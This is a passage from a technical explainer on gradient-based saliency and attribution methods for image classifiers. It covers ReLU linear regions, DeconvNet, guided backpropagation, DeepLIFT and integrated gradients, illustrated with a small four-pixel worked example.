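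Pre-activations can also be exactly zero without rounding. If the four-pixel network receives a black image, all three pre-activations are zero because there are no biases. The usual convention of setting ReLU's slope at zero to 0 then gives an entirely black map, while a slope of 1 would give (3, 1, −1, −2). Neither map matches the effect of brightening each pixel. Brightening pixels 1, 2 and 3 changes the score at rates of 3, 1 and −1 respectively, while brightening pixel 4 has no effect because it makes unit C's pre-activation negative.

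### Linear regions

The gate describes the forward calculation as well as the slope, because ReLU(z) = gz. (The sigmoid has no such property: σ(z) is not σ′(z) times z.) A ReLU layer therefore computes h_l = G_l(W_l h_(l−1) + b_l). For two hidden layers, substituting the first into the second gives

h_2 = G_2 W_2 G_1 W_1 x + G_2 W_2 G_1 b_1 + G_2 b_2

The first term is a matrix times the image, and the rest does not contain the image except through the gates. Multiplying by the output weights, with one row for each class, gives all the logits in the form

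f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

This is an affine function, a weighted sum plus a constant, whose coefficients depend on the image only through the gates. The row of W(x) for the chosen class is the gradient of that class's logit. The same form holds with max pooling, which selects values as gates do. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, note that the gradient and the weights in W(x) coincide for ReLU and max pooling but generally differ for attention, layer normalisation and smooth activations such as GELU.

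Images that open the same gates form a linear region, where W(x) and b(x) are constant, and so is the saliency map. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N gate patterns, which Glorot and colleagues describe as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters. In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues proposed consulting second derivatives where the gradient vanishes, but this gives no information about a ReLU network's logit because its second derivatives are zero throughout each region.

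The boundary of a first-layer unit is the set of images for which its pre-activation z is zero. The distance from an image to this boundary is |z| divided by the length of the unit's weight vector. In the four-pixel network, the distances are 4/√10, or about 1.26, for unit A and 0.5 for units B and C. Moving the image a distance of less than 0.5 in any direction therefore leaves the map unchanged. AlexNet has 650,000 units, so an image is likely to lie much closer to some boundary.

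Without biases, b(x) is zero and the score equals the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the pixel value. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, derive this from the fact that multiplying the image by a positive number k multiplies the score by k. In the four-pixel network, the sum is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3.5, which matches the score 4 − 0.5 + 0. For the sigmoid version, the same sum is −0.24, although the score is 0.63.

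In a network with biases, the gradient accounts for only part of the score, and b(x) accounts for the rest. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradient stays the same after a small change in a hidden unit's bias or a change of any size in an output bias. A larger change in a hidden bias can move a boundary past the image and so change the saliency map.

Overall image brightness also affects the saliency map less than in a sigmoid network. Nair and Hinton observed that, without biases, brightening an image by a constant factor cannot switch any unit on or off. Doubling the four pixels gives pre-activations of 8, 1 and −2, so the gates and the map stay the same. With the sigmoid, the same doubling made pixel 4 about 200 times as bright as pixel 1 in the map. With biases, brightening can switch ReLU units. If unit B had a bias of −0.8, its pre-activation would be −0.3 for the original image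 and 0.2 for the doubled one, so its gate would open.

### The jump when a gate opens

When the image crosses a boundary, the map changes abruptly, and the size of the change follows from the sum over routes. Take a unit k and separate the routes that pass through it from those that do not. Each route through k has a first part, from a pixel to the pre-activation z_k, and a second part, from the output h_k to the score. Any first part can join any second part, so the sum over these routes is a product of two sums:

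∇s = r + g_k δ_k ∇z_k

Here r is the contribution of all the other routes, δ_k = ∂s/∂h_k is the backward signal at unit k, and ∇z_k lists the derivatives of its pre-activation with respect to the pixels. None of these three quantities contains the gate g_k. If the gate opens and no other gate changes, the gradient therefore changes by

Δ∇s = δ_k ∇z_k

When the gate closes, the map loses the same amount. The score does not jump, because h_k is zero at the boundary and grows continuously from there. For the same reason, the pre-activations in later layers change continuously, so their gates normally do not switch at the moment of crossing.

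For a first-layer unit, ∇z_k is the unit's row of weights, so the jump adds that row, multiplied by the backward signal, to the gradient. For a unit in a deeper layer, ∇z_k is a mixture of the weight patterns of the active units below it and can cover a much larger part of the image.

In the four-pixel network, unit C has a backward signal of 1 and ∇z = (0, 0, 0, −2). Its gate opens when pixel 4 becomes negative. Raw brightness values are never negative, but negative inputs are common in practice because many programs, including AlexNet's, first subtract an average from each pixel. If pixel 4 moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the score rises by only 0.02, but the gradient jumps from (3, 1, −1, 0) to (3, 1, −1, −2), and pixel 4 goes from black to second brightest in the saliency map. In the sigmoid version, the slope of unit C would stay at almost exactly 0.25 throughout.

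A smaller step across the boundary would produce the same jump. Satkiewicz and colleagues attribute part of the visual noise in ReLU maps to such jumps, in which a slight change in the image removes or restores a whole component of the map.

### How a derivative becomes exactly zero

A pixel's derivative in a ReLU network can be exactly zero for several reasons:

- Every route from the pixel to the score passes through at least one closed gate. This is why pixel 4 is black. In a sigmoid network it happens only through rounding.
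- The open routes cancel. If a pixel feeds two open units with weights 2 and 1, and their output weights are 1 and −2, its derivative is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Training rarely produces weights that cancel exactly.
- The weights on the routes are zero, or there are no routes. A filter that covers one pixel at a time and moves two pixels per step, for example, never reads three quarters of the image.

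Max pooling can also block a path, because it passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each window. In all these cases, the zero correctly describes the effect of a very small change to the pixel, but the map does not show which reason applies. This matters for larger changes, which can unblock a path but cannot create a missing connection.

### Closed gates in convolutional networks

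In the four-pixel network, each pixel has a single route, so one closed gate blackens that pixel. In a convolutional network, each pixel has many routes. A unit in the first layer applies a filter, a small grid of weights, at one position in the image. When the unit's gate is open, it adds a copy of the filter, multiplied by the backward signal, to the gradient at that position. For example, a vertical-edge filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right adds two parallel stripes. A closed gate removes these stripes, but the copies from other filters and from overlapping positions remain.

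Dumoulin and Visin's 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image shows the difference. If the top left unit is inactive, it passes no gradient to the nine pixels it covers. Only the corner pixel loses its only gradient path. Four pixels along the edges keep one of their two paths, and the four central pixels keep three of four. With a second filter in the layer, even the corner pixel would have another path.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels and moving four pixels per step. A pixel away from the border lies in four, six or nine positions of each filter, so it feeds between 384 and 864 units. If each unit's ReLU had an 80% chance of being in its zero region, independently of the others, the chance that even the minimum of 384 were all in that region would be about 1 in 10^37.

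Gates in a real network are not independent. On a patch of uniform colour, an edge filter whose weights sum to zero in each colour channel has a pre-activation equal to its bias at every position, so all its units there open or close together. AlexNet's max pooling also passes the backward signal to at most about a quarter of the first-layer units. Some pixels therefore have far fewer open routes than these counts indicate, but a typical pixel still has many. Closed gates mostly change which filter patterns appear in the map, and where, rather than leaving isolated black pixels.

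### The two maps side by side

The four-pixel network has the same weights and pre-activations in both versions, so any difference between the maps comes from the slopes of the activation functions. The relative saliency in the table is the absolute value of each derivative divided by the largest absolute value in the same map.

| Pixel | Sigmoid derivative | ReLU derivative | Relative saliency, sigmoid | Relative saliency, ReLU |
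|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 3 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −0.235 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.393 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pixel 4 is the brightest pixel in the sigmoid map but black in the ReLU map, while pixel 1 goes from nearly dark to brightest. The sigmoid's slope is largest at z = 0 and falls with distance from it, so unit C, at −1, has 79% of the maximum slope and unit A, at 4, has only 7%. ReLU's slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so A has the full slope and C has none.

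Changing pixel 4 slightly confirms that its zero derivative is correct. Raising the pixel from 0.5 to 0.51 moves unit C's pre-activation from −1 to −1.02, and lowering it to 0.49 moves the pre-activation to −0.98. ReLU returns 0 in each case, so the score stays at 3.5. In the sigmoid version, raising the pixel lowers the score by about 0.004 and lowering it raises the score by the same amount, which matches the derivative of −0.393.

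Blacking out pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time, by setting each to zero, changes the score by −3, −1, +0.5 and 0, exactly matching the estimates from the ReLU derivatives. For the sigmoid version, the estimate for pixel 1 was only about a fifth of the actual change. The ReLU estimates are exact because none of these changes moves a unit past its boundary. If unit C had a bias of 0.5, the derivative for pixel 4 would still be zero, but blacking out the pixel would activate the unit and raise the score by 0.5. Several methods from 2016 and 2017 address this kind of misleading zero.

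Using the same weights isolates the effect of the derivative, but the comparison is artificial. The two versions compute different scores, 0.63 and 3.5. With more than one hidden layer, their pre-activations would differ too, because the second layer would receive different inputs. In practice, people train each network with its own activation function, whose slopes affect the weight updates as well as the map. Two trained networks therefore differ in both weights and slopes, and comparing their maps mixes the two effects.

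The same change in a weight can have opposite effects on the two maps. If training reduced the weight from pixel 1 to unit A from 3 to 1.5, the pixel's derivative in the ReLU version would halve, from 3 to 1.5. In the sigmoid version it would nearly double, from 0.053 to 0.105, because unit A's pre-activation would fall from 4 to 2.5, where the sigmoid is steeper.

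## 2013 to 2015: the first saliency maps and the altered backward rules for ReLU

In 2013, two papers sent a signal backwards through a ReLU classifier to find which pixels mattered. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used the DeconvNet procedure, which treats ReLU units differently. A year later, a third paper combined the two treatments into guided backpropagation.

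### The gradient as a local linear model

Simonyan and colleagues started with a classifier whose score is a plain weighted sum, s = w^T x + b. Here the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network has no such weights, but near a given image x_0 a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its score by a weighted sum:

s(x) ≈ w^T x + b, where w = ∇s(x_0) and b = s(x_0) − w^T x_0

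The gradient takes the place of the weights. Simonyan and colleagues also described the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object.

In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact throughout the linear region that contains x_0. For the ReLU version of the four-pixel network, w = (3, 1, −1, 0) and b = 0. For the sigmoid version, b is 0.87, which is larger than the score of 0.63, and the approximation loses accuracy as soon as the image changes.

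The network in the experiments resembled AlexNet but had fewer filters. It had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 17.7% of the validation images, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet.

Simonyan and colleagues made each published saliency map by averaging the maps of ten sub-images cropped from the photograph, some of them mirrored. A shifted or mirrored crop activates a different set of ReLUs, so averaging smooths out some of the jumps in the gradient between linear regions. Each of the ten maps holds absolute values, so a positive derivative in one crop does not cancel a negative one in another.

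### Finding objects without boxes

To test whether the bright pixels lie on the object, Simonyan and colleagues entered the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition. Each entry could make five guesses per image, each with a label and a box. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), an entry succeeded on an image if at least one guess had the right label and a box that shared with a true box more than half of the area the two covered together.

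A saliency map often marks only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, so a box around the brightest pixels would be too small. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the map only as a starting point:

1. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the darkest 30% as examples of the background's.
2. A standard segmentation program, GraphCut, used these colours to divide the whole image into object and background.
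3. They drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object.

They repeated this for each of the five most likely classes. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013) describes. That system had learned to predict boxes from labelled examples, whereas the saliency method had learned only from class labels.

Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that they had also beaten their own 2012 entry, which had an error rate of 50.0% on the same images although it did learn from boxes. But the 2013 entry came from a much better classifier, and a wrong label counts as a failure however good the box is. The competition's results make it possible to separate the two:

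| Entry | Learned from boxes | No correct label | No correct label with a correct box | Correct boxes among images with a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2012 | Yes | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68% |
| Oxford, 2013 (saliency) | No | 15.2% | 46.4% | 63% |
| OverFeat, 2013 | Yes | 14.2% | 30.0% | 82% |

The last column is approximate, because the results list each team's best score in each task, and the two scores may come from different entries. It suggests that the saliency boxes were slightly worse than the 2012 boxes and that better labels explain the overall gain. Still, 63% is a good result for a method trained without boxes. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that the Oxford team switched to a network trained to predict boxes in 2014 and won the task with an error rate of 25.3%. Researchers still use the same test for methods that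 learn without boxes, for example in *Region-CAM* (2025).

The test measures whether a map finds the object, not whether the map is faithful to the network. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and produce a poor bounding box.

### DeconvNet

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know what pattern in an image makes a particular hidden unit respond. They ran the image forward, set every other output in that unit's layer to zero and carried the remaining value back to the pixels. Going back through each layer took three steps:

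1. Unpool. During the forward pass, the program records which position held the largest value in each max-pooling window. These recorded positions are called switches. On the way back, the program puts each value in its recorded position and fills the rest with zeros.
2. Rectify. The program sets negative values to zero. A ReLU layer's outputs are never negative, and Zeiler and Fergus argued that a reconstruction of those outputs should not be negative either.
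3. Filter. The program applies the transposed filters, which means flipping each one vertically and horizontally.

The resulting pictures helped them improve AlexNet. They saw that its first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail and that its second layer contained artefacts caused by moving the first-layer filters four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two, which also improved classification. Clarifai, the winner of the 2013 ImageNet classification task, used the same technique to choose its network designs.

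Zeiler and Fergus checked the pictures by sliding a grey square over the input image. When the square covered the structure shown in the picture, the corresponding feature map's response fell sharply. But the class score could depend on something else. In one photograph of people and a dog, the strongest feature map responded to the faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog.

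Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with the gradient layer by layer. Both use the flipped filters for a convolution, and both send the signal to the position of the largest value for max pooling. They differ only at the ReLU, where the gradient depends on the sign of the unit's pre-activation and DeconvNet depends on the sign of the backward signal. AlexNet also contains a normalisation step, which DeconvNet skips on the way back. Mahendran and Vedaldi found in *Salient deconvolutional networks* that skipping it makes little difference to the pictures.

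### Three rules for a backward signal

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed to apply both checks at once and called the result guided backpropagation. Suppose that a unit has pre-activation z and receives the backward signal R at its output. The three methods send the following signal on to the unit's inputs, before multiplication by the weights:

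| Method | Signal passed on | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 | g R |
| DeconvNet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | max(0, R) |
| Guided backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | g max(0, R) |

Here g is the unit's ReLU gate. Everything else in the backward pass stays the same.

Only the gradient rule gives the derivative of the score, because the chain rule includes the factor φ′(z), which is g, and no further condition on R. Springenberg and colleagues state that the other two methods "do not compute a true gradient". Mahendran and Vedaldi note that only the gradient can be interpreted immediately, as the effect of slightly changing a pixel.

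The product formula shows how the methods differ. Let P_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit in layer l that receives a positive backward signal and a 0 for every other unit. Then the maps are:

- Gradient: W_1^T G_1 W_2^T G_2 … W_L^T G_L v
- DeconvNet: W_1^T P_1 W_2^T P_2 … W_L^T P_L v
- Guided backpropagation: W_1^T G_1 P_1 W_2^T G_2 P_2 … W_L^T G_L P_L v

DeconvNet's product contains no G, and its P matrices depend only on the weights and the score being explained. In a network without max pooling, the map of a class score is therefore the same for every image. With max pooling, the map depends on the image through the switches.

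### The three rules on four pixels

In the four-pixel network, the backward signals at units A, B and C are the output weights 1, −1 and 1. The rules treat the units as follows:

| Unit | z | R | Gradient passes | DeconvNet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying these signals by the units' weights, (3, 1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 0, −2) for C, gives three different maps:

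- Gradient: (3, 1, −1, 0)
- DeconvNet: (3, 1, 0, −2)
- Guided backpropagation: (3, 1, 0, 0)

Pixels 1 and 2 are the same in all three maps because unit A is active and raises the score.

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both give pixel 3 a saliency of zero. The pixel feeds unit B, which is active but lowers the score, so the backward signal at B is negative and both rules set it to zero. Brightening pixel 3 from 0.5 to 0.6 would still lower the score by 0.1.

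Pixel 4 appears only in the DeconvNet map. Unit C would raise the score if it were active, and DeconvNet's backward rule does not depend on whether it is. The value −2 is the derivative that pixel 4 would have if C's gate were open. The gate is closed for this image, but pixel 4 is still the second-brightest pixel when the map shows absolute values.

The −2 also shows that these rules can leave negative values in a map. They block negative signals at the units, but the last step multiplies by the first layer's weights, which can be negative. Guided backpropagation can also give a pixel a negative value if the pixel has a negative weight into an active unit that raises the score.

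This network has no max pooling, so DeconvNet would produce (3, 1, 0, −2) for every image, even a black one. The other two maps change whenever a ReLU gate opens or closes, unless the backward rule would block that unit's signal even with the gate open.

### The case for blocking negative signals

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new method because they had replaced the max pooling in their networks with convolutions that move two pixels at a time. On ImageNet, one such network with 12 convolutional layers had a top-1 error rate of 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%, with about a sixth as many weights. But it had no switches, and DeconvNet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers.

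DeconvNet still worked for the lower layers. Springenberg and colleagues explained that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which a backward pass can reconstruct without using any image. A unit in a high layer responds to many patterns, such as dogs in various poses, so no single picture can represent them all. The method must then use information from a particular image, which the ReLU gates can supply in a network without max pooling.

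The gradient uses those gates too, but it also passes on negative signals from units that reduce the response of the unit or class under study. If the aim is to show what excites a unit, the patterns that inhibit it make the map harder to read. Guided backpropagation keeps the gates and blocks the negative signals from inhibiting units.

To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the two-pixel steps in the trained network with max pooling to get switches. Guided backpropagation produced equally clear pictures with and without switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Adding max pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network that had used max pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures than DeconvNet.

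Mahendran and Vedaldi, who had arrived at the same rule and called it DeSaliNet, examined which part of it matters most. They combined four ways of going back through a ReLU with two ways of going back through max pooling, either using the switches or putting each value at the centre of its window. The pictures showed the edges of objects only when the method blocked negative backward signals. Adding the ReLU gates made the pictures much sharper, while the switches helped only slightly. The plain gradient gave a fuzzy map in roughly the right place, and DeconvNet gave recognisable shapes that were less confined to the object.

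All these comparisons relied on visual inspection. They show that blocking negative signals makes a map easier to read, but not that the map describes the network better. Nie, Zhang and Patel later proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that the two altered rules partly reconstruct the input image.

### The loss of evidence against a class

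Evidence against a class can disappear from the map, as pixel 3 did. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) criticized both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation for this, and the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) repeats the criticism. If a network gives similar scores to "dog" and "wolf", the features that lower the dog score may be exactly what a user wants to see.

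The altered rules can also discard evidence in favour of a class. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with two inputs, one hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − i_1 − i_2) and the output y = 1 − h. When both inputs are 0.2, h is 0.6 and y is 0.4. Raising either input by 0.1 lowers h by 0.1 and raises y by 0.1, so both derivatives are 1. But the backward signal at h is −1, and DeconvNet and guided backpropagation set negative signals to zero, so both inputs get a value of zero. The rules therefore miss inputs that raise the output by suppressing a unit that lowers it.

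Guided backpropagation can also produce the opposite error, highlighting pixels that have no effect on the score. Suppose an active unit feeds two active units in the next layer, both with weight 1, and one of them raises the score as much as the other lowers it. The gradient adds 1 and −1 and correctly gives the first unit a backward signal of 0. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 before the addition, so the unit gets a signal of 1, which can pass back to the pixels.

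A user can recover some of the missing evidence by computing the guided map for −s instead of s. In the four-pixel network, this reverses the signs of the backward signals, so guided backpropagation blocks unit A and passes the signal of unit B. The resulting map, (0, 0, 1, 0), highlights pixel 3. Subtracting it from the original guided map restores the gradient, (3, 1, −1, 0). This subtraction works for any network with one hidden layer, but generally not for deeper ones, because the rule discards negative signals at every layer.

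How serious the objection is depends on the map's purpose. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show what excites a hidden unit, so they could reasonably leave out what inhibits it. A map meant to explain a class score has to account for both what raises the score and what lowers it.

### No settled version for the sigmoid

All three papers worked with ReLU networks. The gradient rule carries over to any activation function, with φ′(z) in place of the gate. The other two have no settled counterpart for a sigmoid, whose derivative is never negative and never exactly zero, so a sigmoid unit has no closed gate to copy. Several adaptations are possible, and they give different maps of the four-pixel network:

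| Signal passed on by a sigmoid unit | Map |
|---|---|
| σ′(z) max(0, R) | (0.053, 0.018, 0, −0.393) |
| σ′(z) max(0, R) if z > 0, otherwise 0 | (0.053, 0.018, 0, 0) |
| max(0, R) | (3, 1, 0, −2) |

The formula in the top row keeps the sigmoid's slope and blocks negative signals. This seems the most natural version of guided backpropagation, but saturation still makes pixel 1 much darker than pixel 4. Adding the condition z > 0 removes pixel 4, and that removal is hard to justify. A ReLU unit with a negative pre-activation outputs zero, but sigmoid unit C outputs 0.269 at z = −1 and responds to small changes in the pixel.

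The formula in the bottom row is DeconvNet's rule unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus's reason for it would also apply here, since a sigmoid's outputs are always positive. The rule avoids saturation because it leaves the activation function and its slope out of the calculation, but for the same reason it gives the same map as in the ReLU version.

These rules are still used mainly with ReLU. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), which applies guided backpropagation to heart recordings, defines the altered step only for ReLU layers. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, changes the backward pass only at ReLU modules. On a sigmoid network, its guided backpropagation therefore returns the ordinary gradient without an error message. The documentation also warns that the change does not work properly if the network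 applies ReLU as a function instead of a module, so even a ReLU network can produce an ordinary gradient map labeled as guided backpropagation.

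## 2016 to 2017: giving credit where the derivative is zero

The small network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i_1 − i_2), which Shrikumar and colleagues used to criticize guided backpropagation, also shows a weakness of the plain gradient. When both inputs are 0, the ReLU unit outputs 1 and y is 0. When both are 1, the unit's pre-activation is −1, so it outputs 0 and y reaches its maximum of 1. The ReLU's derivative is zero at −1, so the saliency map is black even though the inputs raised y from 0 to 1.

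Removing one input at a time does not help. If i_1 falls to 0 while i_2 stays at 1, the pre-activation rises only to 0 and y is still 1. The score changes only when both inputs fall.

In 2016 and 2017, two groups of researchers proposed methods that compare the image with a reference input, such as a black image, and divide the difference between their scores among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its attribution.

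### Gradient times input

The simplest step in this direction is to multiply each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Shrikumar and colleagues found in 2016 that this improved saliency maps considerably. The product x_j ∂s/∂x_j is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the pixel became 0, so the method implicitly compares the image with a black one.

In the four-pixel network, these products are (3, 1, −0.5, 0) for ReLU and (0.053, 0.018, −0.118, −0.197) for the sigmoid, which are the earlier blackout estimates with the signs reversed. Pixel 1 therefore still ranks only third by absolute value in the sigmoid version.

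The product also has a problem with thresholds. For a single unit ReLU(x − 10), the derivative and the attribution are both 0 at x = 9.9. At x = 10.1 the unit outputs only 0.1, but the derivative is 1, so the attribution is 10.1. The attribution jumps by 10 at the threshold, although the output rises continuously from zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues saw this effect in a network trained to recognise two short patterns in artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. Gradient times input rose suddenly when the match with a pattern reached a certain strength, then differed little between good and very good matches. Some weak matches also received far too much credit.

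### Flattening in a trained network

These examples are tiny, but in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined a much larger network, the 22-layer ReLU classifier GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. They multiplied all the pixel values in 30 random photographs by a factor α and tracked the probability of the top class as α rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original photograph). The curve flattened for every photograph, and for most of them it did so by α = 0.2.

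The logit and the outputs of the inner layers flattened too, so softmax was not the only cause. In a ReLU network without biases, the logit would grow in proportion to α. But GoogLeNet has biases, which allow gates to switch as the image brightens, and normalisation layers, which partly cancel differences in brightness.

The network gave one photograph a probability of 0.9938 for "reflex camera", but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They had computed the map from the probability rather than the logit, so it also contained the gradients of other classes. Even so, the prediction clearly did not depend on the pixels with the largest derivatives.

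### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT in 2016 and revised it in 2017. The program runs the network forward twice, once on the image and once on the reference input, and records every unit's pre-activation in both runs, z and z_ref. It then goes backwards as for a gradient, with one change. Where the chain rule has the activation derivative φ′(z), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses

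m = (φ(z) − φ(z_ref)) / (z − z_ref)

This is the average slope of the activation function between the two pre-activations. The rule follows from the requirement that attributions account for the whole difference between the two runs. Write Δ for the value on the image minus the value on the reference:

1. For a weighted sum z = Σ w_j h_j + b, the bias cancels and Δz = Σ w_j Δh_j. Input j therefore contributes w_j Δh_j, or w_j per unit of its own difference.
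2. An activation function has only one input, so all of Δh comes from Δz. The contribution per unit of difference is Δh/Δz, which is m.
3. Multiplying these factors along each route and adding up the routes, as in the chain rule, gives one multiplier per pixel. The pixel's attribution is this multiplier times Δx_j.

Each step preserves the total attribution, so the attributions sum to s(x) − s(x_ref). If z and z_ref are almost equal, the program uses φ′(z) to avoid dividing by their near-zero difference.

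For ReLU, m is a softened gate. It is 1 if the unit is active in both runs, 0 if it is inactive in both, and between 0 and 1 if it switches. In the opening example, with a reference of (0, 0), the pre-activation goes from 1 to −1 and the unit's output from 1 to 0, so m = 0.5 and each input gets an attribution of 0.5. For the threshold unit at x = 10.1, the attribution is 0.1, the same as the output.

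The rule also corrects the misleading zero in the four-pixel ReLU network with a bias of 0.5 on unit C. That unit has a pre-activation of −0.5 on the image and 0.5 on a black reference, so m = 0.5 and pixel 4 gets −2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5. This matches the effect of blacking out the pixel, which raises the score by 0.5.

### Erasing parts of digits

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a convolutional network that classified MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. They subtracted each pixel's attribution for the new class from its attribution for the original class and erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), choosing those with the largest positive differences. They measured how far the log-odds shifted towards the new class in 1,000 images.

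DeepLIFT performed best, but with the RevealCancel rule rather than Rescale. Using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients, the other new method, did about as well as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that flat regions and thresholds rarely cause problems on MNIST, so this experiment provides little support for replacing the derivative with an average slope.

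RevealCancel handles inputs that cancel each other inside a unit. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two inputs as i_1 − ReLU(i_1 − i_2). At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives i_1 an attribution of 0 and i_2 an attribution of 1. RevealCancel separates the ReLU's positive input, 3, from its negative input, −1. It averages the effect of adding each one before the other and after it. The positive input gets (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and the negative one gets (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. As a result, i_1 and i_2 each get an attribution of 0.5.

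A drawback of RevealCancel is that it can also give credit to inputs of a unit that stays inactive. In the DNA network, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer made the maps less noisy.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argued that experiments alone cannot show which attributions are right. If a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the network or with the method, and testing a map by erasing pixels creates images unlike any the network has seen. They therefore began with properties that any good method should have.

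The sensitivity axiom in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" requires that if the image and the reference differ in a single input and have different scores, that input gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this axiom. The paper's example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a reference of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond x = 1, so the derivative at 2 is zero.

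Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the image. The attribution of pixel j is

A_j = (x_j − x_ref,j) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂x_j (x_ref + α(x − x_ref)) dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in output.

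The attributions always sum to the difference in score, a property called completeness. To prove it, let q(α) = s(x_ref + α(x − x_ref)) be the score at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

q′(α) = Σ_j (x_j − x_ref,j) ∂s/∂x_j (x_ref + α(x − x_ref))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives q(1) − q(0) = Σ_j A_j, where the left-hand side is s(x) − s(x_ref). The sensitivity axiom follows, because if only one input differs from the reference, its attribution must equal this entire difference.

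In a ReLU network, the gradient does not exist where the line crosses a boundary between linear regions, but isolated points do not affect an integral. The proof fails only if part of the line runs along a boundary. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x_1, x_2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the inputs are tied at every point. If a programmer writes this function as x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2), a library that sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 gives attributions of (0, 1), although the inputs play the same role. Replacing ReLU with softplus, whose slope at zero is 1/2, gives (0.5, 0.5).

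A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the difference in score, and they recommended checking this sum each time. DeepLIFT, by contrast, needs only one backward pass.

In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient on 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box in 82 of the photographs, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. Like the earlier localisation test, this does not establish faithfulness, because the network may well use something outside the box, such as the leaf under a butterfly in one of the photographs.

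### The sigmoid network from a black image

The four-pixel sigmoid network shows what averaging does to saturation. With a black reference, all three reference pre-activations are 0, where the sigmoid equals 0.5. The average slopes are:

- A: (0.982 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.1205
- B: (0.622 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.245
- C: (0.269 − 0.5) / (−1) = 0.231

Unit A's slope at the image was only 0.0177, so the average is almost seven times as large. The slopes of B and C hardly change. Multiplying by the weights and the pixel values gives

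(0.362, 0.121, −0.122, −0.231)

Before rounding, these attributions sum to 0.128, which is the score of 0.628 minus the black image's score of 0.5. Pixel 1 is now the brightest, as it was in the ReLU map.

Integrated gradients gives exactly the same numbers. As α goes from 0 to 1, the pre-activation of a unit in the first hidden layer moves at a constant speed from z_ref to z. Its average slope along the way is therefore

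∫₀¹ φ′(z_ref + α(z − z_ref)) dα = (φ(z) − φ(z_ref)) / (z − z_ref)

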